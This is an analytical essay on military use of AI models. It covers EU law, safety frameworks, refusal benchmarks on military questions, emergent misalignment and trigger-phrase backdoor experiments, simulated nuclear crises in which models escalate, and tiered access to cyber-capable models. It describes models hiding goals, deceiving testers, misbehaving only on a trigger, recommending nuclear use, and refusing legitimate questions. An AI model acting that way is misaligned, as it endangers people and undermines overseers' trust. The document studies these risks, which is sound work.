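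European Student Think Tank's *Blind Spots in AI Governance* (2025) quotes a passage that makes clear that a military system comes back under the Act if someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. The Act would cover a police force that screened messages for suspects, but not an army that ran the same program on the same messages. The boundary is unclear in practice because national security is difficult to tell from public security, as Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, notes. A service that detains a suspected bomber could plausibly claim to be protecting either.

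A general-purpose model on the civilian market is not exclusively military, so its provider presumably keeps its duties under the Act even if an army also buys the model. A version made only for security agencies, such as Claude Gov, would probably fall outside the Act.

### Hazards that travel with the model

The main objection to the argument from purpose is that some hazards are present whatever the model is used for. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream" for safety in a specific context, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. They use "upstream" for concerns that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

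A model that picked up a goal in training that its developer did not intend, and hides it, could pursue that goal while scheduling hospital shifts or planning supply routes. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent keeps that ability when a company sells it as a homework helper, and only its safeguards keep a user from getting the instructions. A thief who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities without the contract, the usage policy or the developer's monitoring. Even honest customers can use a model for something other than its stated purpose, as the Copilot example shows.

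These cases are consistent with the claim that harm comes from a system in a setting. Stolen weights cause harm only when someone runs them and uses the results. A model with a hidden goal needs access to something it can affect, such as an email account or a drone, before it can do harm. Someone with a recipe for a weapon still needs materials and a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about pathogens.

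The objection defeats the claim that purpose determines the setting. The developer has one purpose in mind, but a thief or a careless customer can use the model for another, and the model itself can pursue a hidden goal. A defender of the argument could redefine purpose as whatever the system ends up doing, but the claim would then be true almost by definition and of little use to a tester who has to decide before release.

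A model has no single level of safety, since the same screening model can be excellent for sorting complaints and terrible for deciding whom to arrest. But its developer can learn some things that matter for nearly every use, such as whether it deceives its testers. Cullen (2024) takes roughly this position in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and Cullen thinks blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. Bad results on a test for hidden goals would count against using a model for almost any purpose, but passing the test would not show that it was fit to screen intercepted messages.

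Purpose could also affect the model itself, because training for military work might change its behavior elsewhere, a question for experiments.

### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

A frontier safety framework mostly deals with hazards that a model poses wherever it is used. Khlaaf and Myers West object to developers and governments treating such frameworks as a basis for military use. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have lowered the standard by borrowing terms from safety engineering and changing their meanings, a trend they call "safety revisionism".

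Khlaaf and Myers West use the work of Chauncey Starr as their benchmark. Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed ways to decide how much risk from a technology the public should accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the everyday risk people normally accept. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate the risks and society should decide, through its political institutions, which ones to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both, and that they justify the risks by the need to stay ahead of China.

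Established standards also rate safety numerically for a particular use. Engineers rate a protective function by its Safety Integrity Level, which reflects how often it fails when needed. A function at level 1, the lowest, fails between 1% and 10% of the time, while one at level 4 fails at most once in 10,000 times. A screening model that is wrong 1% of the time would be at the most reliable end of level 1, although the comparison is loose because the levels were made for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The Pentagon's own standard, MIL-STD-882, calls for eliminating hazards where possible, minimizing the rest and defining how much risk is acceptable.

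The criticism is most convincing on the "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Engineers need a target before they can argue that a system meets it, but Google DeepMind's framework described using a safety case to help set the target. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that developers claim a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but do not give a probability or define catastrophe.

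They find the same weakness at the Pentagon. Its Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defense, but it tested general capabilities. A new unit devoted to "rapid user-centric experimentation" followed. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, was more cautious and did not recommend commercial models for operational use because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

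Developers have a good argument for testing models beyond a single intended use. MIL-STD-882 can help an engineer check whether a targeting system endangers friendly troops, but testing for that one use would not show whether the same model would help a stranger build a biological weapon. Someone has to look for such dangers before any customer has chosen a use. Khlaaf and Myers West call these capability concerns speculative, but the June 2026 order is evidence against that too. A developer could fairly say that its framework was never meant to replace the Pentagon's own testing. That defense works only if the Pentagon does the testing, and its incomplete answer to DefenseScoop left doubt about whether it does.

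Numerical thresholds are also difficult to apply to AI. Khlaaf herself accepted in a 2023 paper that engineers cannot quantify the failures of machine-learning models as they do those of older control systems. Leveson is skeptical of such figures for any software. In every software-related accident investigation she took part in or read, someone had earlier calculated that the accident could not happen. If the Pentagon insisted on a proven failure rate, it might never approve a language model for a critical task. Khlaaf and Myers West might well welcome that result, but the requirement would in practice be a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

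People also disagree about whether to compare AI with humans. A commander choosing between a model and exhausted analysts will want to know which makes fewer mistakes. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. They have a point, since one model can repeat the same mistake across a million messages, whereas ten analysts will probably make different mistakes. Still, a comparison that counted repeated and unusual errors would be more useful to the commander than no comparison.

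Starr's division of labor is also a problem for Anthropic. If technical experts should not decide which risks society accepts, Hegseth has some reason to object to a vendor holding a veto. But Starr's approach relied on public deliberation, and members of Congress have had trouble even seeing the Pentagon's AI contracts. Executive officials who set the terms in secret meet the standard of public deliberation no better than a company does.

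The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, suggests how an armed force could be strict without relying on invented probabilities. Its officials may base safety decisions only on facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. Before the program began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. Over the next 54 years, according to Leveson, it lost no submarine in the program. To apply the same rule to a screening model, the Pentagon would need results from testing the model on real intercepts in each language, and a record of what happened to the people whose messages the model flagged.

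## What a military purpose does to a model's behaviour

A developer can train a special version of a model for armed forces or remove some of the safeguards around an ordinary one. A military request can also affect a model's behaviour, as when a soldier asks about explosives or an analyst has the model play a head of state. Researchers have studied these effects on commercial models and a few small military ones, but little is public about the versions the Pentagon runs on its own networks.

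Much of the evidence concerns refusals, in which a model declines a request because of its safety training. A refusal can look like a malfunction to an armed force, but it may be the developer's last working protection after the model is delivered. An appeals court also relied on Claude's refusals in the litigation over Anthropic's exclusion.

### Refusals on questions about military rules

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know the US military's own rules and will answer questions about them. The team used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to turn passages on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions. People then checked the answers against the original texts. One question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians but bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the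 attack may proceed only if the unit takes feasible precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the advantage.

Of the 21 models, 15 answered every question. Qwen 3 Next 80B, a Chinese model, refused most often, on nine questions (1.7%), and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six. Together, the models refused 33 times in almost 11,000 answers, or about 0.3%. Johns and colleagues define this false refusal rate as the share of legitimate questions that a model declines because of its safety filters. But they counted as a refusal any reply that did not choose one of the three options, so some of the 33 may have been formatting mistakes.

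After reading the refused questions, the team concluded that certain words had triggered the refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Meta's LLaMA 3 8B declined some questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because of terms like "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen declined questions on the law of neutrality, possibly because they touched on borders and sovereignty. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on a handful of cases, and the team does not report rewording the questions to check. The team had screened the questions for violence so that keywords would not cause refusals. Real military work is full of violent language, so the test probably understates how often these models would refuse in that work.

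Wrong answers were much more common than refusals. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for the best models, with weaker results on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. An officer may not notice a confident wrong answer about a detainee, but can see a refusal and ask a lawyer instead. Johns and colleagues, who work at Virginia Tech, suggest adding a separate program to check a model's output against doctrine and send doubtful cases to a person. The US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation helped fund the study.

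### Refusals on questions that soldiers ask

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found far more refusals, partly because it deliberately used questions that models were likely to refuse. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions of a kind soldiers commonly ask. The team put them to 31 general-purpose models and three military ones. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another language model judged whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission of ignorance.

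| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |

Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions asked. GPT-5 Mini refused none of the questions in ARMOR 2025 but 94.7% of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of the former and 25.8% of the latter. The table therefore does not show how often these models would refuse in routine staff work.

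The paper's authors all work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and would benefit if buyers thought general-purpose models refused too much. The scoring looks fairly robust. When the team tried three models as judges, any two of them agreed at least 98.6% of the time. The team has not yet systematically compared the models' judgments with human ones.

The paper argues that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question. But many of the general-purpose models were accessed through commercial services, where the same question could come from a soldier or from someone planning an attack. Refusing could be sensible there but a serious defect on a closed military network. This fits the argument that safety depends on purpose, because the reply is the same and only the likely user differs.

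Military training did not by itself reduce a model's refusals. EdgeRunner made its 20B model by tuning OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-20b for military tasks, and the two models' refusal rates differ by less than one question in 221. Another of the company's models, EdgeRunner Medium, refused only 33.8% of the questions. It is based on Mistral Small 3.2, for which the team gives no figures, so the military tuning may or may not explain its lower rate. Developers can reduce refusals, but the model then performs somewhat worse on other tasks.

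Both research teams treat refusals as failures, and neither measured how models respond to requests that should be refused, such as a request for help killing prisoners. A model that never refused anything would get a perfect refusal score on both tests. An armed force that wants to stay within the law also needs to know how often a model complies with unlawful requests.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

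A contract document defined OpenAI's "Mission Models" as having "minimal refusal rates". The quoted definition also fails to distinguish mistaken refusals from proper ones, so read literally, it would count a refusal to help with a war crime as a defect. The Pentagon did have a practical reason to want fewer refusals, because soldiers would have little use for a model that refused 95% of the veterans' questions. The Intercept also found that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

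OpenAI says it rejected this wording, but the released documents leave some doubt. The phrase comes from P00003, an update to the July 2025 agreement. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003, but it does not establish which version of the text they were agreeing to. None of the released documents is marked as a draft, and Biddle reports that two of them show the Pentagon's request.

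A Pentagon lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this. The lawyer said the correct version would follow, but gave no date. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, promised The Intercept a full explanation of how the document came to be released, but then stopped replying.

OpenAI's version is probably true. The company and the Pentagon both explicitly deny the clause, and a draft with the same number as the final text could easily be misfiled. They could prove it by publishing the signed page, but neither gave The Intercept the correct contract when asked.

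Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means a model with few or no safeguards. That is a possible reading, though a model can refuse rarely and still have other protections, such as monitoring. When OpenAI defended its classified-network agreement, it said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. This statement is consistent with OpenAI having rejected the clause, but it is vague enough to also allow a model that refuses much less than ChatGPT does, if OpenAI does not consider the missing refusals key.

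### What is public about government versions

Most public information about government-tuned models comes from short descriptions by their developers. OpenAI says that its models for the classified networks run only in the cloud, never on equipment in the field, and that it keeps its own safeguards running and involves staff with security clearances. OpenAI's contract allows its engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the headquarters that command military operations. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but we can conclude little from that, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

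Claude Gov is the best-documented case. It works more readily with classified material, which is a narrower change than refusing less in general. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary based on public and private sources, describes Claude Gov as a customized model that kept its trained refusals. It adds that separate classifiers could block a request and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court record contradicts much of this, since it describes a monitor that can neither block a request nor show Anthropic its scores. The court record is more reliable because both sides accepted the underlying facts. The trained refusals may well be the only one of these protections that could stop a request.

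It is unclear what values Anthropic trains into Claude Gov. Anthropic wrote the constitution it published in January 2026 for its mainline models, which are generally available to customers, and acknowledged in it that some models trained for specialized uses do not fully fit the document. Claude Gov is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic did not list these models or describe how they differ.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the models officials now use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, as "government-tuned" but gives no details of the tuning. It does show that what a model can do depends heavily on the software around it. One official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents or connect the portal to their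 email. Those limits reduce productivity, but they also reduce the harm a faulty model could do.

### Purpose as part of the training data

In principle, a model could do well on all the refusal tests and still have learned harmful behaviour from its military training. The best evidence that narrow training can have such wider effects comes from programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

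The researchers then kept the flawed code the same but had the users in the training examples explain that they needed it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The resulting model showed almost no hostility, so writing flawed code was evidently not enough to cause the effect. The probable explanation is that a malicious assistant would secretly give someone dangerous code, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it is ordinary help. Training on the secret version makes the malicious character more likely to appear elsewhere.

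The researchers also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more often than the insecure-code model but was much less hostile on unrelated subjects. Fewer refusals and general hostility are therefore different problems, and a test for one can miss the other. Another model was trained on examples that contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger phrase. It became hostile when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal. If something similar happened with military training, the bad behavior might appear only in response to requests that looked military, which a developer's civilian tests would not include.

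Neither the insecure-code experiments nor the classroom control used military training data. FitzGerald and colleagues studied a model with military training, but they measured its refusals and accuracy, not whether it had become hostile in other ways. None of this work shows whether training on military data makes a model misaligned.

The classroom control gives some reason for optimism. Military examples that explain who authorized an action, under which rules and for what purpose might teach a model to assist with lawful force and little else. Examples without that context would look more like the secret version of the insecure code. Secrecy could cause this problem if the people who prepare classified data remove the orders and legal reviews behind a strike and leave only the target and the method.

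Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) also suggests that context and reasons matter. In experiments on older Claude models, the team trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice about a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits.

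This is evidence against preparing a military model by training it only on approved answers, since it might pass a test such as ARMOR 2025 and still behave wrongly in a situation the test did not cover. Explaining why the law protects prisoners might work better. But Anthropic studied its own older models using civilian dilemmas, and a soldier's duties sometimes conflict with the values of a general-purpose assistant. A model also cannot verify a stated purpose, so training that makes it more responsive to legitimate reasons could make it easier to deceive with false ones.

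### Simulated crises

Other researchers have looked at what models do when they make military decisions themselves. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues used one of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to run eight "nation agents". The agents' actions ranged from trade deals to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another language model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start, some of it sudden. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear ones were rare. All five models are now obsolete.

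In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had much newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

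At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives that figure for nuclear threats. Payne's paper reports 95% both for nuclear signalling by the two sides and for tactical use, so the headline leaves out the more alarming result. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

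GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. GPT-5.2 also refused 95% of the veterans' questions, so a model that refuses to discuss real military tactics can still order a nuclear strike in a fictional crisis.

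Payne's design probably encouraged escalation. In some prompts, Payne told a leader that an opportunity might not come again, or described the leader as unpredictable. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the story's. The percentages for each model are also very rough because there were only 21 games.

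Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a larger and simpler test. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI data company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. About half concerned a crisis or conflict, in which a model had to recommend one of five actions:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
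- the use of conventional force
- a nuclear threat
- the use of nuclear weapons

The others covered arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programs and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The team produced 9,514 prompts by varying the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure, then ran each prompt five times on each of eight models.

Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Those doctrines also appeared in the models' reasoning, including China's policy of not using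 nuclear weapons first.

The difference between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. The two sides in Payne's tournament made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup>). The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models, the scenarios, and an opponent that fights back.

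The inconsistency of the answers may matter more to an armed force than any of these averages. When Jensen and colleagues repeated the same escalation prompt five times, the model gave the same answer each time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

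The multiple-choice format probably hid some moderate advice. When the researchers reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers. In arms control they chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options did not offer. The study also made no comparison with humans, so the main results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than officers would have been. An earlier US–China war game by Lamparth and colleagues included national security experts and found that models could be more aggressive than the experts.

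Games like these can show that a model has a tendency, and how easily a deadline or a different country changes it. One clear case is enough to refute a claim that a model will always be cautious. But a game cannot show how likely a deployed system would be to recommend a nuclear strike, because a real headquarters would use a different version of the model, with its own instructions, documents and tools. Models also learn from a great deal of Cold War strategy and fiction, so a model told to play a president in a crisis may be continuing a familiar kind of story.

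These simulations also leave out the person who would read the advice. An experienced commander might dismiss a suggested nuclear threat, or might come to see such threats as normal after reading several of them. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing complete systems together with their users. The Pentagon could give the same crisis scenario to two groups of officers, one with its classified model and one without, and compare their decisions.

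## The case for directing capable systems toward beneficial uses

Before anyone tests a military model, developers and funders choose which technologies to work on first and who may use them first. Some philosophers and technologists see those choices as one of the best chances to make powerful technology safer. Amodei uses related reasoning to defend supplying AI to the armed forces of democracies.

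### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial value. People can still affect how fast technologies arrive, and so which comes first. Bostrom therefore recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, that means working on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back anything that helps people make biological weapons.

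This policy is now usually called differential technology development. Sandbrink and colleagues (*Differential technology development*, 2022) proposed it as a principle for governments, research funders and companies, and cited low-emission energy as a case where societies already follow it. They favor speeding up defensive technologies such as vaccines, safety technologies that make a risky product less dangerous, and substitutes that provide the same benefit at lower risk, such as wind power in place of coal.

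Directing capable systems toward beneficial uses can change the order in which technologies arrive, whereas speeding up or slowing down all research equally cannot. Suppose a tool for making a virus deadlier is five years away and a vaccine against the resulting virus is eight years away, leaving the world exposed for three years. If all research went twice as fast, the tool would arrive after two and a half years and the vaccine after four. If all research went half as fast, they would arrive after ten and sixteen years. The vaccine would arrive first only if its development sped up enough relative to the tool's.

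Accelerationists can cite the same numbers, because doubling the speed cuts the exposed period to a year and a half. But vaccines are only part of a society's protection, and the other parts, such as laws, inspectors and hospital training, don't improve faster just because laboratories do.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a more builder-friendly version called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) accepted that delaying technology usually has very serious downsides, but considered AI different enough to deserve unusual care. He wants people to build tools that make it easier to defend against disease, hacking, misinformation and physical attack. The "d" also stands for decentralization, because he prefers protections that don't require trusting a powerful central protector. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*,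 Nielsen (2023) observed that this position cannot be reduced to "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

Buterin's 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, showed more clearly how d/acc differs from general acceleration. It supported legal liability for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to slow development by cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time.

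### Premises and objections

The argument common to Bostrom, Sandbrink and Buterin has four steps:

1. Technologies differ in how far they favor protection over harm.
2. The order in which they arrive affects how much harm they do.
3. Developers and funders can change that order.
4. So they should bring protective technologies forward and, where possible, hold dangerous ones back.

Dual use is the obvious difficulty for step 1. A program that designs proteins could help someone fight a virus or spread one, whereas an air filter that removes viruses from a hospital ward is almost useless to an attacker. Even a purely defensive device can be destabilizing. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses, partly because a country that felt safe from missiles might be more willing to strike first.

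A supporter can reply that the premise requires only differences of degree, and that funders can choose between an air filter and a protein designer. This reply works for specific products but much less well for a general-purpose model, because its developer can mainly control the safeguards, the tools around it and who gets access.

Step 2 is easy to accept for software, where a repair installed before an attack prevents it. The effects of research are much harder to predict. Researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to a mass market, which brought in money for building stronger models. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its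 timing. They add that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread, when its effects are easier to see.

Competition threatens step 3, because a developer that holds back a dangerous system may only lose the market to a rival who copies it. Bostrom's starting point already allows for this. If nobody can stop a technology forever, restraint can only delay it, but the delay is valuable if people use it to prepare. Copying does much less damage to the other half of the policy, because a rival who copies a vaccine or a security tool spreads the protection further.

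Funders have previously changed the order in which technologies arrive, as governments did by subsidizing solar panels before they could compete with coal. On a smaller scale, 80,000 Hours promoted a startup program for defensive technologies alongside its podcast interview with Buterin. The program paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

Even if the first three steps are true, step 4 does not quite follow. Delay harms the people the technology would have helped, and somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous. A government that can hold back a competitor's product could easily abuse that power. Paying for more vaccines raises fewer of these problems than forbidding research, so the argument is much stronger for speeding up protection than for slowing down everything else.

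### Arming democracies

Amodei's argument depends more on who has a technology than on what it is. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace on its own. Better surveillance and propaganda could help a dictator stay in power. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, by securing its chip supply, building quickly and slowing its adversaries. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and share the other benefits with countries that supported it.

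*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, argues that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents.

Bostrom allowed for this argument in 2002, writing that a technology that helps attack and defense equally is neutral for security unless responsible countries develop it, in which case their lead is an advantage. Ukraine is probably the best example for Amodei's side. Amodei calls the partially autonomous weapons in use there vital to the defense of democracy, and a country under invasion can't protect itself with air filters and software repairs. Amodei also says Anthropic's position has cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, because it cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But the company sells to the Pentagon, so it also has a commercial interest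 in the argument.

One reply is that the policy feeds an arms race. Chinese officials cannot be sure how the United States will use its lead, so they have to plan for the worst. They could respond by speeding up their own program, stealing an American model or deploying barely tested systems. Each of these would make the world more dangerous, including for the democracies.

Amodei could answer that China is racing anyway, and that export controls on chips lengthen the democracies' lead and give them time to be careful. The extra time would be a benefit if they used it for testing. But a coalition that aims at military superiority will be tempted to use it to build the next weapon, especially if its leaders think the lead is temporary. The argument is incomplete without a commitment about how to use the lead, and the goal of staying ahead makes that commitment harder to make.

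Democratic governments can also misuse what they buy. A system that tracks enemy soldiers could also track protesters, and each administration inherits the models its predecessor ordered. Amodei acknowledges this danger, which is why Anthropic kept its red line on mass domestic surveillance, though the company cannot tell whether the Pentagon respects it.

Democracies have courts, legislatures and a free press, which give them more ways to discover and stop abuse than a dictatorship has. This is the best reason to treat the two differently, but abuse in secret military programs is the hardest for those institutions to catch and stop. Arming a democracy can be a beneficial use of AI when the threat is real and someone outside the executive can check what the government does with the system, but not merely because the buyer holds elections.

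### Systems that answer questions

Another proposal is to direct AI toward beneficial uses by building different kinds of systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would form theories about the world from data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, weighing several explanations by probability instead of committing to one.

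A biologist could ask the Scientist AI which of five compounds was most likely to block a virus, then test that compound in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues also propose using it as a guard on other AI. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit.

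The Scientist AI design mainly addresses the danger of a model with a hidden goal. It offers less protection against a person with a harmful goal, who could ask the model which compound was most likely to kill. A programmer could also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step toward a goal, carrying out that step and reporting the result. Customers also want agents because agents can carry out tasks for them. The proposed guard partly addresses this last problem, since a developer could sell an agent with a Scientist AI checking its actions.

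Narrow systems have fewer possible uses than general ones. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, cannot plan a bombing raid. But narrowness offers little protection against misuse within a system's own field. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes an experiment by Urbina and colleagues with their company's drug-design software, which normally penalized toxic molecules. When they reversed that setting, the software produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

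Researchers in science and medicine can reasonably prefer narrow tools, because they often need one difficult prediction and can check it by experiment. In computer security, developers have recently made a lot of progress with general models, and Anthropic chose to direct one of these models toward beneficial uses by controlling access to it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). The partners received Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased general-purpose model that Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organizations had access at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

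Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Anthropic's, and acknowledged that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards for a general release. Defenders could find and repair flaws in important software before such models became widespread.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a "differential access program", which is more accurate than "differential development" because Anthropic built the dangerous ability and then chose who could use it first. A critic could fairly say the company created part of the emergency it was responding to. The main defense is Anthropic's prediction about other companies, which is plausible given how close some of them were.

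Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

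Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations rose 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

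This assessment complicates the case for Glasswing. The model's clearest advance was in writing exploits, a skill attackers need, so its protective effect came largely from restricting who could use it. Exploits also help defenders, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real, but the same model would have weakened security if criminals had had access to it.

### Access after Glasswing

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with a program for other security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as studying malicious software. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test. Specialized Access is for a few organizations that test power grids, flight systems and similar targets, and Anthropic and the US government review its applicants together.

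Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 performed under different safeguards. Anthropic gave the model 50 attempts at planning and carrying out simulated multistage cyberattacks.

| Access | Attempts that safeguards blocked | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

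A developer can make the same model far less useful for attack by changing the protections around it. The test doesn't measure how well the blocks work against someone who disguises an attack as ordinary programming. Government teams can also qualify for Red Team Access, and a team that can break into its own network has most of the skills needed to break into other networks.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

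Partners found many flaws in the first months. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in an earlier version. In wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that show users a bank's website is genuine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

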